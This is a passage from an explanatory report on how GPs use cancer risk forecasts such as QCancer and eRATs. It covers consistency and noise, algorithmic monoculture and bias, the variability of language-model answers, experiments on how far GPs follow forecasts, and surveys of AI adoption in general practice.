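The example is much simpler than general practice. Nobody can observe one patient's true risk, so researchers have to check forecasts on groups of patients. A real formula also overestimates risk for some patients and underestimates it for others, even though it makes the same error for anyone with the same entries.

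The most serious simplification is that squared error counts an estimate 3 points too low the same as one 3 points too high. Algorithm A's estimate of 1% is below NICE's 3% referral threshold, so GPs who followed it would not refer this patient. If the GPs' own estimates were roughly normally distributed, about 80% of them would be above 3%. Algorithm A would therefore lead to a worse decision, even though its error is less than a fifth of the GPs' error.

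### Replacing judges with models of themselves

Consistency can improve judgement even without new medical knowledge. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used the personality questionnaires from his work on psychotic and neurotic patients. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated the profiles of 861 patients. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a regression that predicted their ratings from the 11 scores in each profile. He did not use the patients' diagnoses, so the regression captured only how that psychologist usually weighed the scores. He then compared the regression's ratings with the psychologist's.

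| Source of the ratings | Correlation with the actual diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Typical model of a psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Simple formula using five scores | 0.44 |

The models were more accurate than 86% of the psychologists they imitated. When Goldberg built each model from only a tenth of the profiles and tested it on the rest, it was still more accurate than the psychologist 72% of the time. Goldberg's explanation was that boredom, tiredness, illness and distractions make people rate the same profile differently from one day to the next, while a model of their habits gives it the same rating every time.

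However, removing inconsistency raised the typical correlation by only 0.03, less than a fifth of the gap between the psychologists and the five-score formula. Most of the formula's advantage came from using better weights. Averaging all the psychologists' judgements also improved predictions more than modelling one psychologist, because it cancelled out some of their individual quirks, but a general practice could not ask 29 GPs about every patient.

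Goldberg explained when a model should win by using the lens model, an idea from the psychologist Egon Brunswik. A judge cannot see the outcome directly and has to infer it from cues, such as symptoms or test scores. The lens model equation breaks the judge's accuracy into parts:

*r*ₐ = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *C* × √(1 − *R*ₑ²) × √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

- *r*ₐ is accuracy, the correlation between the judgements and the outcomes.
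- *R*ₑ is how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcome.
- *R*ₛ is how closely the judge's answers follow a weighted sum of the cues, a measure of consistency.
- *G* is how well the judge's weighted sum agrees with the best one.
- *C* is how far the judge picks up something relevant that neither weighted sum includes.

For Goldberg's psychologists, the average *G* was 0.68, *R*ₑ was 0.46, *R*ₛ was 0.77 and *C* was 0.08. The first half of the equation is therefore about 0.24 and the second about 0.05. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* explains that a model of the judge is perfectly consistent, so *R*ₛ becomes 1. This raises the first half to 0.31 and reduces the second to zero. The model loses whatever the psychologist noticed beyond the weighted scores, but it gains slightly more from consistency.

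Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined lens model results from 259 judgement tasks, with almost 320,000 judgements. People's accuracy averaged 0.55 and their consistency averaged 0.80. Models of the same people would have had an average accuracy of 0.64. These figures come from a working paper, and the published version (2008) covers a slightly different set of 249 tasks.

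The models' advantage was larger when the judges were inexperienced, had no chance to learn the task and were given the cues instead of having to find them. A GP is usually experienced and has to ask about symptoms, so a model of a GP might have a smaller advantage over the GP.

A later analysis supports that caution. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) covered 52 tasks and excluded studies in which people received feedback. Models of judges improved the correlation by 0.07 on average, but by only 0.03 for experts. In medicine the gain was zero, with a confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.12. In the only medical study that involved GPs, 40 GPs decided whether to prescribe an antidepressant to hypothetical patients. Models of the GPs agreed with an expert on the guidelines slightly less well than the GPs themselves did.

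Kaufmann and Wittmann then corrected a subset of the results for measurement error and similar problems, and the gain in medicine rose from nothing to 0.35. Because the estimate depends so heavily on these corrections, the medical evidence is unsettled.

These studies probably understate what a shared formula could do for GPs. They measure accuracy by correlation, which ignores level noise. If one GP's estimates were always 5 points higher than another's, both sets of estimates would correlate equally with outcomes, although the first GP might refer many more patients. QCancer also differs from a model of a GP because its developers derived its weights from patients' diagnoses. If GPs do not know how much weight each symptom deserves, as the vignette studies suggest, QCancer's weights may help them more than its consistency does.

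### When everyone gets the same wrong estimate

Variation between doctors can protect patients from one doctor's mistake. In the vignette study of lung cancer, GPs referred 46% of the patients above the threshold. If their mistakes were independent, a patient who saw two GPs would have about a 71% chance of being referred by at least one. But if both GPs followed a formula that put the patient's risk too low, a second opinion would make no difference.

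Computer scientists and philosophers call the use of one algorithm for every decision of a certain kind "algorithmic monoculture". Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised the idea in 2021. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), they found that when many institutions use the same model, its errors become perfectly correlated and the benefit of having several decision-makers disappears. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) adds that a shared rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisy, independent judgements would. Each GP practice might therefore become more accurate by adopting the same calculator, while some patients lose any chance of a different answer.

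An American case shows how large a shared error can be. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a commercial algorithm that health systems used to choose patients for extra care, typical of tools that affected millions of people. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. The algorithm used the predicted cost of a patient's care as a proxy for how ill the patient was. Because Black patients had less access to care, the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients, so their scores were too low. Correcting the problem would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

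QCancer predicts diagnoses, not costs, so it does not have that fault. But a diagnosis also depends on access to care. If people in some group see their GP less often or get fewer tests, a model built from their records may underestimate their risk of cancer.

The worry about shared errors has good replies. GPs' mistakes are not independent either, since most GPs missed the same few lung patients with breathlessness. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) also questions whether using a single algorithm makes it more likely that the same people lose out everywhere.

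A shared error is also easier to find and correct. Obermeyer and his colleagues could trace the problem to one design choice because the same algorithm had scored all the patients. No one could correct thousands of GPs' separate habits by changing one piece of software. But someone has to check the algorithm's results for different groups of patients, and until they do, the error affects everyone who uses the tool.

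In *When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making*, Poodiack Parsons and Torenvlied (2025) used a computer simulation of four decision-makers, similar to police officers on patrol, who met 1,000 residents at random and received advice on whether to detain them. Surprisingly, biased advice did less damage when it was noisy, because the decision-makers then relied more on their own beliefs. Removing noise from the advice also did not make the number of detentions vary less between runs.

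The second result has little bearing on whether two GPs would treat the same patient alike, because the simulation measured variation in totals. The first is plausible, but it is a poor reason to prefer noisy forecasts. Developers can correct a forecast they know is biased, and noise would also weaken the influence of a good forecast.

### Different records of the same patient

A formula gives consistent results only if the people using it enter the same facts. For a patient who coughs up blood, the eRAT figure for lung cancer can be 2.4% or 9.2%, depending on whether the GP asked about weight loss and recorded it. The calculation is the same in both cases, but the results still vary because doctors ask different questions.

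Prescribing records can have the same effect. *Ethical and legal implications of implementing risk algorithms for early detection* (Brigden, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) discusses CanPredict, a model that estimates the ten-year risk of oesophageal cancer from GP records. One of its predictors is the use of proton pump inhibitors, drugs that reduce stomach acid. People can also buy some of these drugs without a prescription, so two people with the same heartburn who take the same tablets could get different estimates if only one of them got the tablets from a GP. CanPredict's developers used statistical methods to fill in missing values, which avoids treating every gap as a healthy answer but cannot recover what a particular patient would have said.

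Karelaia and Hogarth found that, in tasks with more than three cues, judges who had to work out the cues for themselves were less consistent than judges who were given them (0.75 against 0.83), but more accurate (0.62 against 0.46). Across all the tasks, judges who found their own cues seemed to be using information that the researchers had left out of their models. A GP who departs from a standard set of questions may miss a symptom on the list, but may also discover something important that the list leaves out.

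Standard questions would remove some of the variation. Kahneman told Nesterak that the Apgar score, a simple rule for assessing newborn babies, removes almost all the noise between doctors. Doctors who use it check the same signs and combine them in the same way. QCancer also standardises the questions if a GP works through its whole form with the patient, but an automatic prompt does not, because it uses whatever earlier doctors recorded. Age, sex and blood results depend less on the doctor's questioning than recorded symptoms do, although a doctor still has to order the blood test.

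### Agreeing on the risk but not on the referral

GPs given the same risk estimate would still have different thresholds for referral. In a 2025 study, Kostopoulou and colleagues asked 200 GPs how many people without cancer they would be willing to refer urgently to find one person with it. The median answer was 33, which implies a threshold of about 2.9%, almost exactly NICE's figure. But the answers ranged widely, with clusters around 20 and 50, which imply thresholds of 4.8% and 2.0%. Another 17% of the GPs would accept 90 or more, which implies a threshold of about 1.1% or lower.

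These figures are only a rough guide to behaviour, because they did not predict which GPs would refer more of the study's hypothetical patients. GPs' views on the benefits of referral did predict this, even after the GPs had seen QCancer's estimate.

A shared risk estimate may still be worthwhile. Without one, two GPs who disagree about a patient cannot easily tell whether they differ about the risk or about what to do. If both accept a figure of 2.5%, they know they disagree about the threshold for acting. A guideline can then recommend a threshold, or the GP can ask what the patient prefers.

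Some of the remaining variation is also desirable, because patients want different things. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, a review of research on noise in medicine, distinguishes predictive judgements, which estimate a true value, from evaluative judgements, for which no true value exists. Estimating the chance that a patient has cancer is predictive, but deciding whether a frail patient should have a colonoscopy to find out is partly evaluative. The case for consistency is therefore much stronger for the estimate than for the decision.

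### What happens when doctors can overrule the formula

If GPs are free to ignore a forecast, much of the noise may return. Suppose they accept Algorithm A's 1% for the patient in the example three times out of four, and use their own estimates the rest of the time, choosing at random when to do so. The mean squared error then rises from 9 to 19.75, and the noise is 4.3 points, over two-thirds of what it was without the algorithm. If GPs instead always moved their estimates halfway towards the algorithm's, the noise would be only 3 points. Frequent small adjustments can therefore leave estimates more consistent than occasional complete rejections.

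Criminal sentencing in the United States offers a discouraging comparison. Guidelines introduced in 1984 limited how far judges could vary the sentences for similar crimes, but they became advisory in 2005. According to Kahneman, judges were happier after the change, but the variation in their sentences returned to roughly its earlier level.

Forecasts for GPs have always been advisory, so this history might suggest they will have little effect on variation. But GPs may have less reason than judges to resist a number that differs from their own. Judges tend to see their own sense of justice as the proper standard for a sentence, whereas few GPs would think their own estimate defines a patient's risk.

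Some overrides are right, as with the recent clear colonoscopy, and a rule against them would make estimates more consistent but less accurate. Forcing doctors to follow a formula could also fail in practice. Kahneman warned that people will sabotage a system if it makes them feel that their job no longer needs thought. He recommended delaying intuition instead of forbidding it, so that people assess each fact of a case before forming an overall view. For a GP, that could mean asking about each symptom in turn before deciding whether the patient seems to have cancer. This approach would make the GP's judgement more consistent even without a calculator.

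### Language models can change their answers

The argument from consistency applies to fixed formulas such as QCancer, but not to every AI system. A language model draws each word fragment of its answer from a probability distribution, so the same question can produce different answers. *A pragmatic workflow for integrating large language models into toxicological risk assessment* explains that one word choice partway through can change the rest of the answer. Rewording a question without changing its meaning can also change the answer.

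Random sampling causes much of this variation, but some neural networks produce forecasts without it. Delphi-2M, for instance, calculates the same disease rates whenever it gets the same medical history. Randomness is involved only when a program uses those rates to simulate possible futures.

*Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* (Landon, Savage and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models on four hospital cases, five times each. Doctors also disagree on these cases, such as whether to restart a blood thinner after a bleeding ulcer. Some models changed their recommendation in two of the five runs. Only OpenEvidence, a model trained on medical literature, gave the same recommendation in all five runs of each case. The models' recommendations also differed on all four cases, so which model a doctor consults could affect the advice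 as much as which colleague they ask.

The consistency of large language models has varied widely across studies of cancer treatment. In *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, published in 2026, all three runs agreed in 61 of 90 combinations of case and guideline. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, a review, describes one study in which only 32% of ChatGPT's answers about 362 breast cancer patients were fully consistent, and another in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 100% consistent on head and neck cancers. The models, cases and definitions of consistency differed, so these figures do not give a general rate. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* found that answers varied less on real cases of rare disease than on medical exam questions, so harder cases do not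 always produce more variation.

A stable average score can hide changes in individual answers. In *Performance of large language models on the radiation and cancer biology practice* exam, which tested models that are now old, GPT-3.5 scored between 60% and 62% on five attempts at the same 335 questions, but changed its answer to between 21% and 33% of them from one attempt to the next. *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation*, a study from August 2026, found much less variation, with any two runs agreeing on 95.1% to 96.6% of 408 items. In *A Multidimensional Evaluation of Large Language Model Responses*, another 2026 study, ChatGPT's answers to 75 questions about high blood pressure varied more than Gemini's.

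None of these studies tested whether a language model gives the same percentage risk of cancer each time it assesses the same patient. Small changes would matter near NICE's 3% threshold. Averaging repeated answers would reduce any variation, but not bias. If a model's estimates had a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, the average of five independent runs would have a standard deviation of about 2.7 points.

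Landon and colleagues suggest that doctors consider asking a model more than once or consulting several models. This would show a GP when the advice is unstable, but a GP who already had a view could stop at the first answer that agreed with it. Software could prevent this by running the model a fixed number of times and reporting the average and spread of the results. Even with such software, a patient's estimate might rise or fall between two appointments although nothing in the record had changed, because developers sometimes release new versions of a model without users noticing.

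## What do GPs do with a risk forecast, and when do they trust it?

In experiments, GPs who see a calculator's risk estimate usually move their own estimate towards it, but they change their referral decisions much less often. In their everyday work, few GPs use a cancer calculator.

### Estimates before and after the forecast

In an experiment published by Kostopoulou and colleagues in 2022, 157 GPs estimated the bowel cancer risk of 20 hypothetical patients and rated the likelihood of an urgent referral on a five-point scale from "highly unlikely" to "highly likely". For each patient, they then saw QCancer's risk figure, without knowing which algorithm had produced it, and gave both answers again. GPs who wanted to keep their first answers had to retype them, so that nobody would keep an answer just to save effort.

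The GPs' first estimates were higher than QCancer's in 70% of responses, lower in 23% and identical in 7%. After seeing QCancer's figure, GPs changed their answer about referral 26% of the time. Most of these changes were small, such as from "likely" to "highly likely". GPs switched from leaning towards referral to leaning against it, or the reverse, in only 3% of responses (95 of 3,140), with almost equal numbers in each direction.

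High figures influenced GPs more than low ones. The odds that a GP would change their answer about referral were nearly three times as high when QCancer's estimate was above the GP's first estimate as when it was below. One GP wrote that a low figure made little difference "but a high likelihood does".

This caution makes sense if the GP suspects that the calculator has left something out, because most GPs consider a missed cancer much worse than an unnecessary referral. But it limits how far a calculator can reduce unnecessary referrals. An eRAT prompt appears only when the risk is 2% or more, so it could not reassure a GP anyway.

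Even so, GPs in the experiment became slightly less inclined to refer overall, because they had overestimated risk much more often than they had underestimated it. The share of "likely" and "highly likely" answers fell from 69.3% to 67.6%. If GPs had followed NICE's 3% threshold exactly, the share would have been 60%, since 12 of the 20 patients had a QCancer risk above 3%.

### What counts as an appropriate referral

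Kostopoulou and colleagues also tested whether the decisions improved. They classed an answer as appropriate if the GP was likely to refer a patient whose QCancer risk was 3% or more, or unlikely to refer one whose risk was lower. The share of appropriate answers rose from 63% to 68%. The researchers counted every "uncertain" answer as inappropriate, so part of the rise came from GPs making up their minds. When uncertain answers were excluded, the share rose from 75.2% to 77.5%.

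The published counts imply that, judged by the 3% threshold, 77 of the 95 switches were correct and 18 were wrong. A GP might have estimated a patient's risk at 20%, learned that QCancer's estimate was 4%, and decided that a referral was no longer necessary. That is understandable, but it counts as a change for the worse because 4% is still above the threshold. The researchers had not told the GPs about the threshold, and only four of the 94 GPs who left comments at the end mentioned it.

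A more serious problem is that the experiment used QCancer both to advise GPs and to judge whether the advice helped. If GPs had followed a calculator with badly wrong figures, the same method could have shown the same apparent improvement. The experiment therefore shows that GPs' decisions came closer to QCancer and the NICE threshold, but not that real patients would benefit.

The GPs' unaided estimates also moved slightly closer to QCancer's with practice. The average gap fell from 17.3 percentage points in the first session to 15.7 in the second, at least a day later. Several GPs said they had learned how much particular symptoms matter. But all of the GPs saw QCancer's figures, so there was no comparison group, and some of the gain may have come from getting used to giving percentages.

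### How far GPs move towards the figure

Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, used the same GPs' answers to measure how much the algorithm influenced their estimates. Their measure, the weight of advice, is the share of the gap that a person closes:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − algorithm's estimate)

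Suppose a GP puts the risk of the man with loose bowels at 20%, sees a forecast of 5%, and revises the estimate to 12%. The GP has moved 8 of a possible 15 percentage points, so the weight of advice is 0.53. A GP who ignored the forecast would score 0, and one who adopted it would score 1.

The average was 0.54, but few responses were close to it. GPs kept their own estimate in 29% of cases, adopted the algorithm's in 27%, and ended up near the midpoint in only 12%. The average gap between the GPs and the algorithm shrank from 16.5 points to 6.4. Because GPs so often either adopted the algorithm's estimate or ignored it, some of the disagreement among them probably remained.

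GPs in the English experiment made larger revisions when the forecast was further from their own estimate, though the increase slowed slightly as the gap widened. On the researchers' fitted curve, widening the gap from 10 to 20 points adds about 7 points to the revision, and widening it from 40 to 50 adds about 6. This is encouraging, because a good forecast is most useful to the GPs who are furthest from it. Earlier research had suggested that people dismiss advice that is very different from their own view. For example, in a study of 15 Australian GPs who used QCancer in consultations with actors, experienced GPs said they ignored it when it conflicted with their judgement. If the GPs in the English experiment had done the same, they would have revised less when the gap was very large than when it was moderate.

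GPs who were more certain of their first estimate, and so gave a narrower range around it, changed it less after seeing the algorithm's forecast. They may have been overconfident. Another possible explanation is that a GP whose first estimate is low, such as 4%, will usually give a narrow range and cannot be far above the algorithm's forecast, so has little room to revise down.

A weight of 0.54 is high compared with one set of earlier experiments, in which people advised by other people mostly had weights between 0.2 and 0.3. Pálfi and colleagues still argue that the GPs should have moved almost all the way to QCancer's estimate, because its figures come from the records of 2.5 million patients. That is fair for these vignettes, which contained only facts that QCancer uses. A GP with a real patient may know something else that matters, such as the result of a recent colonoscopy, and would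 then be right to move less.

All these results may overstate how open GPs are to forecasts. The researchers invited GPs from their own database and told them that the study was about algorithms, so GPs who liked the idea of using algorithms may have been more willing to take part. But the experiment may have weakened the algorithm's influence, because GPs wrote down their own estimate before they saw the forecast, which they do not normally do, and people tend to stay close to an estimate they have written down.

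### Why decisions change less than estimates

A GP can accept a new risk estimate and still have no reason to change the decision. In the 2022 experiment, GPs who became less inclined to refer a patient had lowered their estimates from 22.6% to 7.6% on average. Both figures are well above NICE's 3% threshold, so a GP who applied it would refer in either case.

The 2025 experiment by Kostopoulou and colleagues showed that values also matter. Its 200 GPs, none of whom had taken part in the 2022 experiment, each assessed nine patients with possible bowel cancer, three at low risk (1% to 2%), three at moderate risk (5% to 9%) and three at high risk (21% to 40%). This time the GPs answered the referral question first and then described the risk as negligible, low, medium or high. They then saw QCancer's estimate and could revise both answers.

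| | 2022 experiment | 2025 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| GPs, and patients per GP | 157, 20 | 200, 9 |
| Referral answers that changed | 26% | 25% |
| "Likely" or "highly likely" to refer, before and after | 69.3%, 67.6% | 64.9%, 64.2% |
| Appropriate answers, counting "uncertain" as inappropriate | 63.1%, 68.4% | 68.7%, 74.7% |
| Appropriate answers, leaving out "uncertain" | 75.2%, 77.5% | 84.6%, 86.5% |

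When GPs in the second experiment changed their referral answer, they moved away from referral 268 times and towards it 176 times. Three-quarters of the net gain in appropriate answers came from patients the GP was uncertain about before or after seeing the estimate. Without those patients, the improvement was not statistically significant, although a Bayesian analysis moderately favoured a real effect. A forecast may therefore help undecided GPs most.

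After considering the nine patients, the GPs rated how much urgent referral at each level of risk would benefit and harm patients, the NHS or society, and themselves or their practice. Of these ratings, benefit to patients predicted referral most strongly. Each extra point on the four-point benefit scale went with a rise of 0.30 on the five-point referral scale, or 0.15 after allowing for how high the GP thought the risk was. Benefits and harms to the NHS or society also predicted referral, but there was no evidence that benefits or harms to the GPs themselves did.

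Seeing QCancer's estimate did not significantly weaken the influence of these values on GPs' referral decisions. The links were slightly weaker afterwards, so a small effect is possible. GPs rated their values after making their decisions, and some may have given ratings that fitted what they had just decided.

Kostopoulou and colleagues explain the results with fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people remember the exact number but decide mainly on its gist, such as "this risk is high", and on simple principles like "better safe than sorry". A GP who follows that principle might respond the same way to risks of 20% and 8%. This fits the finding that GPs differ fairly consistently in how readily they refer.

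### Saying, relying and relying wisely

A GP who says she trusts QCancer is expressing an attitude. If she changes her estimate when she sees its figure, she is relying on it. Attitudes and behaviour often diverge, and neither shows whether she relies on QCancer wisely, following it when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

In the 2022 experiment, a random half of the GPs first read a short description of how researchers had built and tested the algorithm. These GPs learned, for example, that the algorithm gave higher risks to patients with cancer than to those without it about 90% of the time. Of the 80 GPs who read the description, 90% said they would trust the estimates, and the same share wanted such a tool in their practice. At the end of the study, they rated the algorithm about a third of a point higher on a seven-point scale than the other GPs did.

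However, their decisions did not detectably differ from those of the other GPs. They revised their risk estimates by only 0.4 percentage points more than the other GPs, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 less to 1.9 more. The average revision was about 10 points, so the description had at most a small effect. Pálfi and colleagues suggest that many GPs already had a good opinion of such algorithms. If so, a description might matter more to sceptical GPs, who may have been less likely to volunteer.

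Surveys can also make doctors seem more resistant than they are. In a survey reported by Pulse, only 1% of doctors said they would follow an AI system's judgement if they disagreed with it. GPs in the 2022 experiment adopted the algorithm's estimate outright far more often than that. They changed their referral decisions less readily, but the published counts imply that they still reversed about 12% of their clear decisions that conflicted with QCancer's figure and the 3% threshold. They may have been more willing to change than the survey suggests because the algorithm gave them a number and left the decision to them.

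### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" for people's reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In their experiments, people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to rely on it, even if they had seen it outperform a person. Participants seemed to forgive human errors more easily than the model's.

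By contrast, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm appreciation* that members of the public gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Pálfi and colleagues report that the weight given to an algorithm's advice ranged from 0.35 to 0.45 in a series of these tasks. But national security professionals in one of the experiments gave it a weight of only 0.15 to 0.30, even on subjects outside their expertise.

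These findings are compatible, because people may start out with a good opinion of algorithms and lose it when they see one fail. The alternative to the algorithm also matters, because someone may prefer a formula to a stranger's guess but their own judgement to both. Professionals may have more confidence in their own judgement, which would explain the low weights among the security staff. The GPs' average weight of 0.54 shows that weights are not this low in every profession. The GPs used a real algorithm built for a task they knew, and most already had a favourable view of cancer calculators.

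Doctors' preferences between human and algorithmic advice are less clear. Kostopoulou (2026), in *Advice taking in medical decision making*, writes that researchers have not yet compared the two directly in clinicians. Two studies outside general practice come close, but their results differ. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer*, palliative care staff gave more weight to advice about whether a patient would soon die when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from another clinician. But preliminary results from Spatscheck, Airich and Wirsing (2026), in *Why Clinicians Still Trust Humans Over (Gen)AI Systems*, show that clinicians rated identical advice as more trustworthy and competent when it carried a clinician's name. The palliative care trial measured reliance and the other study measured opinions,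 so clinicians may rate human advisers more highly and still follow an algorithm.

Pálfi and colleagues doubt that GPs will avoid cancer calculators because of algorithm aversion in the strict sense, which means losing trust in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. They reason that a GP sees too few cancers to notice a calculator's errors. QCancer's risk estimate of 4.65% for the man with loose bowels could still be right even if he turns out not to have cancer.

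This argument has two weaknesses. First, a GP who cannot see errors also cannot learn when to distrust a forecast. In experiments with other tools, *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* found that wrong advice swayed doctors reading chest X-rays, and Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, found that physicians kept trusting an AI's mistaken classifications despite contrary evidence. Second, GPs may treat a run of clear test results as false alarms, even if the forecasts were well calibrated.

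Clinicians notice some failures straight away. For *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, Barry, Zhu and colleagues (2022) interviewed 29 American primary care clinicians who had used an AI tool that looks for signs of a weakly pumping heart in electrocardiograms. One had received alerts about patients with known heart disease and said, "After the first couple of doing that, I started almost disregarding." The AI may have read those electrocardiograms correctly, but the clinician learned nothing new from the alerts.

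### Do explanations help?

The description in the 2022 experiment covered the algorithm in general, but an explanation of one patient's result might help more because the GP could check it. If a program showed that weight loss accounted for much of the man's risk, the GP could ask whether he had been dieting or whether someone had recorded his weight wrongly.

*Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking* (Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues, 2022) reports a study of doctors, nurses and healthcare assistants who received diagnosis forecasts from an AI system. The advice had more influence when the system explained it, which is useful if the advice is good but does not necessarily improve judgement. Digital Health Insights (2026) describes a recent study in *Nature Medicine* in which primary care physicians and members of the public diagnosed skin lesions from images. In some situations,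 adding an explanation to the AI's prediction seemed to do more harm than good, perhaps because explanations are persuasive in themselves.

Clinicians also have to explain a forecast to the patient. Some in Barry's focus groups found it awkward to telephone someone without warning and suggest heart failure "because a computer said so". One imagined a patient asking how such a good doctor could have missed the problem. *Pancreatic Cancer Risk Assessment Tools in Primary Care* (Claridge, Cooke and colleagues, 2025), a review of ten studies, describes one group of GPs who wanted a cancer calculator to show advice on what to do first, with the percentage available if they needed it. That might save time, but it would make it harder for a GP to apply a different threshold for a patient who wanted one.

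### How many GPs use forecasts?

The 157 GPs in the 2022 experiment took part in the summer of 2020. At the start, 69% knew of cancer risk calculators, but only 47 (30%) said their practice's record system included one. Of those 47, four always used it, 24 sometimes did and 19 never did, so only 18% of the whole sample used a cancer calculator at all.

GPs with access to a calculator rated such tools slightly lower than the full sample did, averaging 5.5 against 6.0 on a nine-point scale. The difference may be due to chance or to the particular software, but it does not suggest that access alone makes GPs more positive about these tools.

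More recent surveys cover AI in general. *How are GPs using AI?*, a 2025 report by the Nuffield Trust with the Royal College of General Practitioners, surveyed 2,108 UK GPs and found that 28% used AI tools in their work, most often for writing notes. Only 28% of these users, or about 8% of all the GPs surveyed, used AI to support clinical decisions. *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence* (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,005 UK GPs in January 2025 and found that 25% used generative AI, meaning tools such as ChatGPT that produce text. Among these users, 27% asked it to suggest possible diagnoses and 24% used it for referrals. In the previous year's survey, 20% of GPs used generative AI, according to Digital Health's *One in five GPs using AI tools in clinical practice*.

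Use has probably grown since then. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* found that over 80% of 1,692 US doctors in all specialties used AI professionally, double the share in 2023. They too used it mainly for documents and summaries. Predictive tools seem to be much rarer. In the Royal College of Physicians' *Snapshot of UK physicians*, 19% of the 317 hospital doctors who answered a question about AI said they used it to support clinical decisions, but fewer than 23 said they used it to predict changes such as a patient's deterioration.

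These figures don't measure how many GPs now use QCancer or an eRAT. A GP who asks ChatGPT what might be causing a patient's symptoms gets a list of suggestions, and any percentage in it may never have been tested against patients' outcomes. Luke Allen, a primary care researcher at Oxford, writes in *GenAI and clinical decision making in general practice* (2026) that no interviews or observations show what GPs ask tools like ChatGPT or how they apply the answers. In Blease's survey, 95% of GPs had received no professional training in using these tools.

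Many GPs use AI despite serious doubts about it. In the Nuffield Trust survey, about 70% of users were worried about clinical errors and 80% about their legal liability. Among GPs who did not use AI, the figures were 83% and 89%. Part of the worry is about regulation. In the Royal College of General Practitioners' *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work* (2025), Becks Fisher, a GP who directs research at the Nuffield Trust, describes a "wild west" of tools without national regulation in the NHS. Some local NHS bodies forbid all use of AI, while others encourage GPs to try it.

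### Time and interruptions

*AI and Primary Care* (Katonai, Arvai and Mesko, 2025) reviewed 73 studies and found that AI tools were often accurate but hard to fit into daily work. Time is the most common worry in interviews. Six of the ten studies in Claridge's review recorded concerns that cancer tools would lengthen consultations, although some GPs and patients thought the tools would speed up assessment.

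Fletcher, Campbell and colleagues measured the length of consultations in 13 English practices that were using eRATs as part of a trial (*Association between cancer risk assessment tool use and GP consultation duration*, 2025). They matched the software's alerts to the times when GPs opened and closed patients' records. Consultations with an alert lasted 4.0 minutes longer than others, after adjustment for differences such as the time of day and whether the GP saw the patient in person. This is a large difference, since the average consultation lasted 11 to 17 minutes, depending on the practice.

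The alert may not have caused all of the extra time, because it appears for patients with possible cancer symptoms, who would often need a longer consultation anyway. It would have been better to compare them with similar patients in practices without the software, but the researchers could not identify those patients for practical and ethical reasons.

Half-day sessions with at least one alert were 5.9 minutes longer than sessions without one, but the confidence interval ran from 1.5 minutes shorter to 13.4 minutes longer. Fletcher and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of a heavier workload over a whole session, but the interval is also consistent with GPs finishing four or more minutes later. GPs did not seem to make up the time by hurrying later patients, whose consultations were about as long as those at the same point in a session a week later. In most practices, alerts appeared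 in no more than 3% of consultations, so they added little time overall. The study did not count work that an alert created afterwards, such as arranging tests.

A few minutes may still matter to a GP who is already late. Fletcher and colleagues cite a survey in which clinicians said they were less likely to respond to alerts when running late. Patients of the most hurried GPs could therefore benefit least from a prompt.

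Timing also affects how useful an alert is. In the American heart study, alerts came by email, outside the patient's record and often when no appointment was due. One clinician said that ordering the follow-up scan would have been easy with the patient in the room but otherwise meant an extra half-hour phone call. Some alerts concerned electrocardiograms that another department had ordered, and clinicians were unsure who should act on them. Barry and colleagues had chosen the teams that followed the AI's recommendations most and least often, yet the two groups raised much the same complaints. Clinicians' comments about a tool may therefore be a poor guide to whether they will act on its recommendations.

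Experience may affect how useful GPs find a forecast. In Claridge and colleagues' review, some clinicians thought the tools added little to what they already knew, and several thought the tools would help less experienced colleagues most. Clinicians also valued help with vague or unusual symptoms. These are opinions, and in some studies the clinicians had seen only a demonstration or a written example. The vignette studies give little reason to assume that experienced GPs need less help estimating risk.

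### Forecasts for a whole practice

When software ranks a practice's patients by risk, GPs have to decide what to do about people who have not asked for an appointment. *Implementing emergency admission risk prediction in general practice* (Evans, Dale and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with GPs and practice managers in 18 Welsh practices about PRISM, a model that estimates each patient's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next year.

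Most practices used PRISM because the Welsh government was paying them to identify and review high-risk patients. They typically applied it to fewer than 0.5% of their patients over a few weeks. By the end of the study, only two practices said they were still using it after sending in the reports that earned the payment. The software was separate from the practices' own records, so one GP had to find out largely by hand why each patient was on the list.

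The forecasts changed some patients' care. GPs discussed the people on the list at meetings, reviewed their medicines and visited some at home. One practice prepared emergency packs of drugs for patients to use at weekends if they got worse. A few practices added a pop-up to high-risk patients' records so that receptionists could offer them earlier appointments. GPs generally did not tell patients their scores because they feared alarming them.

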